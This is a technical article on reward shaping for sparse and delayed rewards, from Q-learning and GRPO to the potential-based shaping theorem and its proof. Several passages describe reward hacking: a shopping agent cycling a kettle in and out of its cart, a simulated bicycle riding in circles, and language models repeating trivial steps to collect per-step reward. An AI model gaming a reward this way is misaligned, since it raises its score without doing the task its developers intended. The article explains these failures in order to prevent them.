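# Reward shaping for sparse and delayed rewards, from potential functions to learned rewards for language-model agents

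## Why sparse and delayed rewards slow learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds extra reward to a task so that the agent can learn even when the task's own reward comes rarely or late. The technique has a new use now that developers train language models on long tasks. The feedback on these tasks is often a single verdict on the finished output, such as a pass or fail from a set of software tests (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026).

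A language-model agent might have to buy a particular kettle on a shopping website. It reads a page, issues a command such as a search or a click, and repeats this for perhaps 20 turns. At the end, a checker compares the order with the request and gives the agent its only reward, which is 1 for the right order and 0 for anything else.

Reinforcement learning treats the purchase as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state, here the customer's request together with all the pages and commands so far. It takes an action, the website moves to a new state, and a reward follows, which in this task is 0 at every step but the last. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, in symbols $\pi(a \mid s)$; here the language model itself is the policy. One complete attempt, from the first page to the last, is a rollout. The return of a rollout is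 the sum of its rewards, with later rewards multiplied by powers of a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G_0 = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

The return-to-go at step $t$, $G_t$, is the same sum started after that step, so it excludes rewards the agent has already received. The goal of training is to find an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return.

Researchers choose what counts as one step. Yang and colleagues treat each token (a word or a piece of one) as an action, so the state is the text so far, and each action fully determines the next state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers assign credit for an outcome, treats a whole turn as the action when the agent deals with an outside environment, because a website's reply is uncertain and part of its state, such as warehouse stock, is hidden. The same purchase is 20 steps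 long when counted in turns and several thousand when counted in tokens.

The kettle reward is both sparse and delayed, which are separate problems. A reward is sparse when it is zero on almost all steps or almost all rollouts, which makes it hard for the agent to find any reward. It is delayed when it arrives many steps after the action that earned it. A slot machine's reward is sparse but immediate. An agent that already completes half its purchases finds reward easily, but delay still makes that reward hard to use because it doesn't indicate which of the agent's 20 turns mattered.

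### Finding any reward

Suppose the purchase requires 20 choices between two options, and all 20 must be right. An agent that picks at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$, or once in 1,048,576 rollouts. At a minute per rollout, the first success takes about two years on average. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) models this difficulty with a chain in which one of two actions moves the agent forward a step, the other ends the episode, and only the last state gives a reward. Before the first success, every rollout returns 0 whether it goes wrong at the first choice or the last, so the agent learns nothing from a near miss.

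One can see the effect inside a standard algorithm. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state, its running estimate of the return after taking that action and acting well from then on. After each step it moves the entry towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. If the table starts at zero and the reward is zero, the update replaces a zero with a zero. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) works this out for a "combination lock", a task of $H$ steps in which the agent must choose one special action out of $A$ at each of the first $H/2$ steps. Every entry stays at zero until the agent hits the entire combination, which happens with probability at most $A^{-H/2}$ per attempt.

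The example goes back to Sven Koenig and Reid Simmons, who studied in the 1990s how long Q-learning takes to reach a goal in a world where each action has a fixed effect. As Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) explain in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if the table starts at zero and the only reward is +1 at the goal. With the same table but a reward of −1 for every step until the goal, on the order of $|A||S|^2$ steps are enough, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ the number of states. For a corridor of 60 states and two actions, that is on the order of 7,200 steps. Earlier researchers had concluded that such problems took exponential time unless the learning method was augmented. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning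 Algorithms*, proved that changing the reward or the table's initial values can also avoid exponential learning time.

A penalty that is the same everywhere can still guide the agent, because it changes the entries in the table. Once the agent has tried an action, that entry drops to −1 or lower, while the entries for untried actions stay at 0. An agent that picks the largest entry therefore picks an untried action. If it has tried everything nearby, the low values spread back to earlier states and the agent goes elsewhere. The zeros are now optimistic, since they are higher than any return the agent can get. *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2022) reports the same effect for a learner that mostly follows its current estimates and sometimes acts at random. In its analysis, the same starting table is pessimistic under the goal reward and optimistic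 under a shaped one, and learning time is exponential in the first case and polynomial in the second.

The polynomial bound has limits that matter for language models. *Exploration with and without a Map*, a 1993 workshop paper by Koenig and Simmons, assumes that the agent always knows exactly which state it is in, that every state can lead to every other, and that the episode stops only at a goal. The bound covers the steps until the agent first reaches a goal, not until it learns the best route. It is also polynomial in the number of states, which is small in a corridor. When the state is a text, every different sequence of commands leads to a different state, so the 20 two-way choices alone produce over a million final states. The step penalty still makes the agent explore methodically, but the space is far too large to cover.

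Methods that adjust the policy directly, without a table, face a similar problem. They follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that if a policy never visits a rewarding state, its gradient is exactly zero, however bad the policy is. On a chain task of length $H+2$, the gradient is exponentially small in $H$, as are many higher derivatives, up to order about $H/\log H$. A tiny gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is nearly optimal or that it has yet to reach a reward. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) proves more generally that the size of the gradient goes to zero for any stochastic policy as the reward becomes sparser, provided that the policy's log-probabilities do not change too steeply with its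 parameters.

A pretrained language model starts out choosing better than chance, which is a large part of why the purely terminal reward works at all. Modest differences in per-step accuracy greatly change how often the model is rewarded. If it gets each of the 20 choices right 80% of the time, independently, it completes about 1% of purchases. At 97% per choice, it completes 54%.

### Crediting the right action

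Now let the agent succeed often enough, and look at what it can learn from a success. The basic policy-gradient formula, with $\gamma = 1$, is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t\right],$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in the state $s_t$. The return-to-go $G_t$ is its weight. REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of this family, runs some rollouts, averages the bracket over them and takes a step in the resulting direction.

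Using the return-to-go normally helps, because it spares an action from blame or praise for rewards that came before it. With a single reward $R$ at the end it does nothing. Every $G_t$ equals $R$, and the bracket becomes

$$R \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

This formula weights every action in a rollout by the same number. If the agent opened a page about toasters, went back, and then bought the right kettle, the update makes the toaster detour more likely, along with every other action in the rollout. Working out which actions caused a rollout's outcome is called credit assignment, and the formula does this only on average. Over many rollouts, the detour will appear in about the same fraction of failures as of successes, so its contributions cancel. In any finite sample they do not cancel completely, and the remainder adds noise to the update.

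A toy example shows the size of the noise. Suppose an agent makes 100 two-way choices, each at even odds, with one adjustable parameter per choice (the log-odds of the first option), and only the first choice determines success. The true gradient is 0.25 for the first parameter and zero for the other 99. In a single rollout, however, the gradient estimate for each irrelevant parameter is +0.5 or −0.5 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, so its variance is 1/8. The total variance across all 99 is about 12.4, which gives a typical error of 3.5, fourteen times the signal. Averaging over $N$ rollouts divides the variance by $N$, so reducing the noise to the size of the signal takes about 200 rollouts, or about 1,000 with 500 irrelevant choices. In a real language model, all steps share the same weights, so noise from the irrelevant steps also disturbs the relevant ones.

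One can reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, a number that does not depend on the action, from the return. This leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the directions $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ average to zero in each state. In the toy case, subtracting the mean return of 0.5 cuts the variance of each irrelevant term from 1/8 to 1/16 and halves the number of rollouts. A better weight is the advantage,

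$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is now the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy, and $V(s)$ is the policy's average over actions in that state. The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the policy would do on average. For an action that makes no difference it is exactly zero. With exact advantages the toy problem has no noise left: every rollout gives 0.25 on the first parameter and 0 on the rest. The trouble is that nobody hands the learner the advantages, and estimating them for each step from a reward at the end is the credit-assignment problem over again.

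Discounting makes delayed rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 500 steps ahead adds only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, to the value of the current action. Differences in value between actions shrink too. Sowerby and colleagues measured the action gap, the difference in value between the best and second-best action, on a corridor of 60 states with $\gamma = 0.95$. The gap was about 0.0024 with a reward only at the goal and 0.0485 with a penalty per step, some twenty times larger, although both rewards have the same optimal policy. Estimation error can easily hide a gap of 0.0024. For language models, Yang and colleagues give $\gamma = 1$ as the common setting, which avoids this shrinkage but makes a later reward count equally for the first token and the last.

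Language-model rollouts are now long. Zhang puts a mathematical reasoning rollout at 500 to over 30,000 tokens, and an agent's rollout at 10 to more than 100 turns, routinely totaling 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup he cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When the only reward comes at the end, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

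More data does not always solve this problem. Zhang shows with a small constructed example that logs of text, actions and outcomes may not determine even the sign of an action's effect. Suppose a hidden fact about the website, such as which warehouse is open, determines both what the agent does and what would have happened had it acted differently. Then two worlds can produce identical logs even though the action helps in one and hurts in the other. To identify the effect, we can restore the exact state before the action, run both the action and an alternative from there under the same conditions, and average the difference in return. This is straightforward for a mathematical proof in progress but often impossible for a live shop with changing stock.

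### GRPO and groups without gradient

PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method widely used for language models, estimates advantages with a second network, the critic, which is trained to predict the return. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) omits the critic. *Part I* (2025), an empirical study of reinforcement learning for language-model reasoning, traces GRPO to the 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

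1. Take one task, for instance the kettle.
2. Let the current policy make $G$ separate attempts at it.
3. Give each attempt $i$ its outcome reward $r_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. Compute the advantage of each attempt relative to its group: $$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$
5. Use $\hat{A}_i$ as the weight of every token in attempt $i$ and update the policy. A clip, taken over from PPO, keeps any one update small, and a penalty term holds the policy near a reference model.

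With eight attempts and two successes, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. With one success in eight, the success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation thus gives more weight to rare outcomes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the method's biases: questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong receive larger advantages than questions in between.

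As step 5 shows, GRPO leaves part of the delay problem unsolved. It uses the group's mean reward to estimate $V$ at the start of the task and subtracts that same number at every step, so the toaster detour in a successful attempt still gets +1.73. The group mean is the simple baseline from the toy calculation, and estimating it takes several rollouts per task but no trained critic.

Sparsity hurts the method more. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward signal to the gradient. (The standard deviation is also zero; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) mentions the small constant that implementations use to stabilize it.) The same happens if all eight succeed. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, all eight attempts have the same outcome with probability $(1-p)^8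 + p^8$. At a success rate of 1%, about 92% of groups fail entirely, while at 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have eight identical outcomes.

| Success rate | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Average rollouts until one success and one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 92.3% | under 0.1% | 100 |
| 10% | 43.0% | under 0.1% | 10.1 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3 |
| 90% | under 0.1% | 43.0% | 10.1 |
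| 99% | under 0.1% | 92.3% | 100 |

The last column uses a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025). Sampling until the set contains both outcomes takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ rollouts on average, which is about a million for the agent that flips 20 coins.

The table suggests that the group normalization makes good use of a rare success in a group but can do nothing for a group without one. *Part I* makes a broader claim, interpreting the normalization as a kind of reward shaping that keeps the gradient reliable even under sparse rewards.

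The usual remedy is to discard the uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, samples more tasks than it needs and drops those on which the policy scored 0% or 100%, until the batch is full of mixed groups. The main problem was tasks that had become too easy, because the number with perfect scores kept rising during training and left fewer and fewer that contributed anything. Training reached the same performance faster with this dynamic sampling, but *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that such reports usually count learning steps, and that the number of sampling steps is a multiple of that, for example five times as many. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found a case where the filter hurt. With groups of eight, accuracy peaked at around step 75, and from then on the run with dynamic sampling improved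 less than the run without it. The paper's explanation is that filtering can remove the correct responses and leave the inferior ones to be compared with each other. DAPO's rule drops whole tasks, however, so I would put little weight on this explanation and somewhat more on the measured increase in rollouts.

Filtering uses computation to avoid useless updates, but it does not make a hard task yield reward. That requires training on easier tasks first or adding a signal that provides information about the failures.

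### Adding reward, and what can go wrong

Reward shaping in the strict sense means adding a reward $F$ to the task's reward $R$, so that the agent learns from $R + F$. For example, the step penalty of Koenig and Simmons sets $F = -1$ everywhere before the goal. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) describes another example in DAPO, which adds a term to the correctness reward to discourage overlong responses.

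In the kettle task, a designer might give a reward of 0.1 whenever the agent puts the right kettle in the cart. If that takes eight of the 20 choices, an agent that chooses by coin flip will collect its first reward after about 256 rollouts on average, instead of a million. The bonus also arrives closer to the actions that led to it. It therefore makes rewards both less sparse and less delayed, and takes one line of code to add.

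But the agent can also take the kettle out of the cart and put it back. Eleven rounds of this earn 1.1, which is more than the purchase earns. If the number of turns is unlimited, the best policy under $R + F$ never buys anything. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. A bonus of this kind changes which policy is optimal, and a better learner will find the loop sooner.

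Koenig and Simmons proved their bound for episodes that end only at a goal. Outside that setting, even a plain step penalty can fail. If the shopping agent has a command for giving up and the penalty is 1 per step, a successful 20-step purchase returns 1 − 20 = −19, while giving up at once returns −1, so quitting is better. Lowering the penalty to 0.01 makes buying optimal, since a sure purchase then returns 0.8. However, an early policy that succeeds in 1% of its 20-step attempts still averages −0.19, compared with −0.01 for quitting immediately, so the agent may well learn to quit before it learns to shop.

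An extra reward can also slow learning even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Sowerby and colleagues placed a subgoal at every third state of a 60-state corridor and gave each the same reward of −0.7, slightly better than the −1 for an ordinary step. Walking straight to the goal was still optimal, but Q-learning took longer than it did with only the step penalty and the goal reward. It learned faster than in either case when the subgoal rewards rose gradually towards the goal. Rewarding every state helped or hurt depending on the action gap it produced. A 60-state corridor is very different from a shopping website, but the experiment is clean and shows that more frequent reward is not always better.

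One form of $F$, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Most of the extra rewards that people now use for language models do not have that form, or have it only approximately. To judge which of them help, and at what risk to the original goal, we need to ask what each reward is computed from, when it arrives, whether it can change which policy is best, and how it fails.

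## The bicycle experiment and the potential-based shaping theorem

The shopping agent that puts a kettle in the cart and takes it out again has a real precedent. In 1998, two researchers at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal, and it went round in circles. A year later, a theorem showed which extra rewards are safe in every task.

The term "shaping" comes from behavioural psychology, where a trainer rewards an animal for getting gradually closer to the desired behaviour. In 1994 Maja Mataric used the term to mean designing a more complex reward function. In 1997 Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti used shaping to turn an expert's instructions into reward for a real robot while the robot worked.

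### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, set their agent two tasks. The first was to keep a bicycle upright, and the second was to do so while riding to a goal 1,000 metres away.

For balancing, the agent receives five numbers at each time step: the angle and velocity of the handlebars, and the bicycle's tilt from the vertical with its velocity and acceleration. It picks a torque for the handlebars and a sideways shift of the centre of mass, which makes nine possible actions. The simulation adds noise, so the same action can have different effects. *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper by Randløv that reuses the balancing task, gives the reward as −1 for a fall and 0 at every other step. An agent has learned to balance once it stays up for 1,000 seconds, in which time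 it rides 2.8 km at about 10 km/h.

The learning algorithm was Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. It moves the table entry $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next, even if it isn't the best one in the table. To deal with delay, the algorithm also corrects the entries for earlier steps after each new step, with a weight that is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$ for every step back. Randløv and Alstrøm used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, so this factor was 0.94. After a fall, the algorithm therefore corrects the entry for an action ten steps earlier at 54% of full strength, and for one fifty steps earlier at 5%.

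Riding to a goal is harder because balancing and steering interfere with each other. A bicycle that is about to fall needs a quick series of corrections, and Randløv points out that its position relative to the goal does not matter at that moment and may even distract the agent. Randløv and Alstrøm used two neural networks, one to keep the balance and one to steer, and added the shaping reward for driving towards the goal.

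The reward function did not punish the agent for driving away from the goal. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, and the reward function rewarded this, according to the experimenters' report quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016).

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the agent earned one point for every metre it moved closer to the goal and lost none for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres around the start, it gets 60 metres closer during one half of the lap and 60 metres further away during the other. Each lap earns 60 points and takes about 67 seconds. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and takes six minutes. After 17 laps, or 19 minutes, the circling agent has earned more than that, and its total keeps growing with each lap.

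A bicycle could earn more from such a reward by riding straight to the goal, collecting points all the way, and circling there than by circling near the start. But an agent that could not yet ride straight could probably manage a circle, and every lap earned reward. Cook, in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, writes that a reinforcement-learning approach took 1,700 practice rides and still failed to ride straight. His own network of two neurons could ride in a desired direction. Shaping was not strictly necessary for the task, since some twenty years later Le and colleagues used newer learning algorithms to train a single agent to ride a bicycle model to the target without it.

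### The same loop in four states

Klassen's lecture slides reduce the bicycle's problem to four states in a line, $s_1$ to $s_4$, with the goal beyond $s_4$. Each step between neighbouring states gives a reward of −1, the step from $s_4$ into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The best policy from $s_1$ always moves right and earns −3 + 100 = 97.

To speed up learning, we might add a reward of 3 for each step to the right along the line. A step right then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step left still earns −1, so going right and back again earns +1. A direct ride to the goal returns 106, and a ride with ten such detours returns 116. Each extra detour adds 1 to the return, so the agent earns more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

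Whether looping beats finishing depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. From $s_4$, the endless loop has a discounted return of $(2\gamma - 1)/(1-\gamma^2)$, compared with 100 for finishing at once. The loop's return is about 49 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent should finish, but it is about 499 at $\gamma = 0.999$, so looping is better. Language models can similarly learn to repeat trivial steps when developers reward each correct step of a mathematical solution, because each repetition adds reward.

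The fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for each step left. A step left then earns −4, so a step right followed by a step left earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus. We can describe the new rewards by assigning each state a number, 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right and 9 for the goal, and adding the change in this number to the reward whenever the agent moves. These numbers are a potential function $\Phi$. The changes sum to zero over any walk that returns to its starting state, as changes in height do on a hillside.

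### The theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this is the only repair that works in every Markov decision process.

Let the original task $M$ have a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a reward $R(s,a,s')$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$. The shaped task $M'$ is the same except that its reward is $R + F$, where $F(s,a,s')$ is any real-valued function. $F$ is *potential-based* if there is a function $\Phi$ from states to real numbers such that, for all $s$, $a$ and $s'$,

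$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem has two halves.

- **Sufficiency.** If $F$ is potential-based, every optimal policy of $M'$ is optimal in $M$, and every optimal policy of $M$ is optimal in $M'$.
- **Necessity.** If $F$ is not potential-based, there are transition probabilities $T$ and a reward $R$ for which no optimal policy of $M'$ is optimal in $M$.

With $\gamma < 1$ this needs no further conditions. With $\gamma = 1$ returns could be infinite, so the theorem assumes that there is an absorbing state $s_0$, which the agent can never leave and in which it earns nothing more, and that every policy reaches $s_0$ with probability 1 from every starting state. The formula for $F$ then has to hold for every $s$ except $s_0$. The line of four states breaks the assumption about policies, because a bicycle that goes back and forth never reaches $s_0$. With a discount factor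 just below 1, the theorem applies.

The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the sufficiency half of the theorem to work by Porteus in 1975, and credit Ng and colleagues with re-establishing it and adding a partial converse.

Why the discount factor stands in front of $\Phi(s')$ becomes clear when we add up the extra rewards over a rollout of $n$ steps, writing $x_t$ for the state after $t$ steps:

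$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(x_n) - \Phi(x_0).$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total depends only on where the rollout began and ended. If the rollout continues forever with $\gamma < 1$, the final potential's term also vanishes, and the total is $-\Phi(x_0)$ regardless of what the agent did.

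Potential-based shaping adds the same discounted total whether the bicycle rides to the goal, rides in circles or stands still, so it cannot favour any of these behaviours. Suppose the potential is $\Phi = -\text{distance}$ in metres, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal. If it somehow stood still, it would collect $-990 + 1000 = 10$ points at every step, which seems to reward inaction. The discounted sum of those points is $10/(1 - 0.99) = 1000$, the same total that a bicycle collects by riding to the goal or in circles. Without the $\gamma$ in the formula, a loop would earn a small net shaping reward, because the agent would collect the bonus first and lose the same amount later, when it counts for less.

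### Proof that potential-based shaping is safe

The total over a rollout already suggests the result, but Klassen's slides go through a proof that also shows how the values change. It begins with the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal action values of the original task:

$$Q^*_M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*_M(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the random next state. Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides:

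$$Q^*_M(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*_M(s',a')\Big].$$

Now add $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the bracket and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can move inside the maximum, because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action $a'$:

$$Q^*_M(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*_M(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

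The first three terms in the bracket are $R + F$, the shaped reward. The expression $Q^*_M - \Phi$ now appears on both sides, so give it a name, $\hat{Q}(s,a) = Q^*_M(s,a) - \Phi(s)$:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s') + F(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Big].$$

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so $\hat{Q}$ must be it:

$$Q^*_{M'}(s,a) = Q^*_M(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

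An optimal policy picks an action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state. Shaping lowers every action's value in a state by the same number $\Phi(s)$, so it changes neither the ranking of the actions nor the optimal policies.

With $\gamma = 1$, the absorbing state has value 0 in both tasks, so the identity can hold there only if $\Phi(s_0) = 0$. Subtracting $\Phi(s_0)$ from every potential ensures this and does not change the differences between potentials. In the line of four states, the potentials 0, 3, 6, 9 and 9 become −9, −6, −3, 0 and 0. Choosing $\Phi$ when an episode can end in several different ways has caused trouble in practice.

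The same identity holds for every policy, optimal or not, so a policy falls short of the optimum by the same amount in the shaped task as in the original. This matters because a learner rarely reaches the optimum.

It also rules out a larger action gap as the reason potential-based shaping helps, because lowering every action's value in a state by the same amount leaves the gap unchanged. The step penalty that Sowerby and colleagues tested made the gap twenty times larger, so potential-based shaping alone cannot account for its effect. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value of a state under their penalty is about 20 times its value under the goal reward, minus 20. The multiplication increases the gap. Ng and colleagues cite the familiar fact from utility theory that multiplying rewards by a positive constant preserves the optimal policy, but adding a potential does not multiply the rewards.

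### Why no other extra reward is always safe

Take $\gamma = 1$ and suppose first that $F$ depends only on the two states and not on the action. There are two ways to get from a state $x$ to the end: directly, or through another state $y$. If $F$ pays the same total by both routes, whatever $x$ and $y$ are, then

$$F(x,s_0) = F(x,y) + F(y,s_0).$$

Set $\Phi(x) = -F(x,s_0)$ and rearrange, and this becomes $F(x,y) = \Phi(y) - \Phi(x)$. So an $F$ that never distinguishes between routes is potential-based.

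If $F$ is not potential-based, then for some $x$ and $y$ the direct route from $x$ and the detour through $y$ earn different amounts of shaping reward. If the detour earns 3 more, an adversary can build a task in which the agent must choose between these two routes at $x$, and set $R$ so that the direct route is better by 1.5. The detour is then better by 1.5 in the shaped task, so an agent that learns perfectly from $R + F$ ends up with a policy that is 1.5 worse than the best one in the original task. The same construction works for any difference if the true advantage is set to half of it.

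An $F$ that depends on the action is even easier to exploit. If two actions lead to the same next state and $F$ adds 3 more to the reward for one of them, the adversary can choose a true reward that makes the other better by 1.5, and the shaped reward will still favor the worse action.

In the argument, the adversary chooses $T$ and $R$ after seeing $F$, whereas a designer chooses $F$ for a task that is already known. For that task, an extra reward that doesn't come from a potential may be harmless. In the line of four states, a bonus $b$ for each step right, with no penalty for going left, has no potential and changes the return of a right-and-left pair to $b - 2$. With $b = 3$, the agent gains 1 each time it repeats the loop. With $b = 1$, it loses 1 each time, so riding straight to the goal is still the only optimal policy. The bonus of 1 would become harmful if the reward for each step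 were $-0.4$ instead of $-1$.

The plain step penalty behaves the same way. With $\gamma = 1$ it is not potential-based, because a loop of ten steps adds −10 to the return, whereas potential-based shaping would add zero. The penalty doesn't change the optimal policy in a maze where the only way out is to reach the goal, but it can change the optimal policy for a shopping agent that is able to give up.

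Ng and colleagues include this qualification in their abstract, where they write that any other transformation may give worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP". *Inverse RL*, a set of course notes, adds that more changes to the reward may be safe once the transitions and the original reward are fixed. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this extra freedom in ADOPS, a shaping method that preserves the set of optimal policies while letting the total extra reward depend on the agent's actions, which a potential does not allow. They report that ADOPS learns in complex sparse-reward environments where other methods struggle.

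So an extra reward that doesn't come from a potential isn't necessarily harmful, but the designer has to give a task-specific reason why the agent can't gain from any loop or detour. Such reasons are hard to check in a task with more than a handful of states. The check would have been easy for the bicycle, because a lap around the starting point is about the simplest possible loop.

### The best potential is the answer itself

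The theorem allows any $\Phi$, including useless ones. The identity in its proof implies that the agent has to learn $V^*_M - \Phi$, where $V^*_M(s)$ is the optimal value of state $s$, the return from there under the best policy. Setting $\Phi = V^*_M$ speeds up learning most because it makes this difference zero in every state.

For the four states in a line, the optimal values are as follows.

| Potential | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
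|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| −9, −6, −3, 0 | 106 | 104 | 102 | 100 |
| 97, 98, 99, 100 (equal to $V^*_M$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row a step right earns −1 + 1 = 0, the step into the goal earns 100 − 100 = 0, and a step left earns −1 − 1 = −2. The immediate reward now separates good actions from bad ones, and an agent that looked only one step ahead would act perfectly. All the delay has gone. A table that starts at zero already holds the right entries for every move to the right, and the agent only has to find out that going left is bad. (Wiewiora later proved, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, that adding such a reward has the same effect on learning as starting the table from the potential.)

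The repaired bonus does less well in the second row. The potential gives an immediate reward for each step right, which helps, but it also moves the values the agent has to learn further from zero, because the potential rises by 3 per step while the true value rises by only 1.

But $V^*_M$ is what the agent is trying to learn, and a designer who had it could read off the best policy and skip the training. In practice $\Phi$ is a guess. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give an example close to the bicycle, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright and the only reward is a penalty for a crash. All other states look alike to the agent until many updates have spread the penalty back to them. A potential that falls as the pole leans away from the vertical quickly gives the agent evidence that tipping is bad. According to the slides, an agent that mostly follows its current estimates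 will also explore the promising states earlier.

A bad guess does the opposite. If the potential on the line instead falls by 3 with each step right, moving right earns −4 and moving left earns +2, so an untrained agent will be drawn to the wrong end. A step right followed by a step left still earns −2 in total, so the optimal policy is unchanged and the agent should eventually find it, after wasting some of its exploration. Under the theorem, a bad potential harms only learning time, but that can still be serious for an agent with a fixed budget.

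### The grid-world experiments

Ng and colleagues tested guesses of this kind on a square grid, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. The agent can try to move north, south, east or west. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise moves the agent in a random direction. Every step gives a reward of $-1$, and there is no discounting. Because of the random moves, even an agent that always tries to move away from the goal eventually reaches it, so the task meets the theorem's condition for $\gamma = 1$.

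To guess $V^*$, they estimated how long the journey takes. A move towards the goal makes 0.8 steps of progress on average from most states, because the random moves roughly cancel out. The Manhattan distance, the number of horizontal and vertical steps to the goal, then gives

$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance}(s, \text{goal})}{0.8}.$$

On a ten-by-ten grid, for example, opposite corners are 18 steps apart and $\Phi_0$ at the start is −22.5, meaning an estimated 22.5 steps to the goal. Ng and colleagues compared learning with $\Phi_0$, with $0.5\,\Phi_0$, and without shaping. The half-strength version represents a designer's estimate that has the right form but is off by a factor of two.

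Moving one step closer to the goal raises $\Phi_0$ by $1/0.8 = 1.25$, and moving one step away lowers it by the same amount. The averages in the table include the effect of random moves and apply away from the edges of the grid.

| Potential | Step closer | Step away | Average when aiming at the goal | Average when aiming away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $0.5\,\Phi_0$ | −0.375 | −1.625 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
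| $\Phi_0$ | +0.25 | −2.25 | 0 | −2 |

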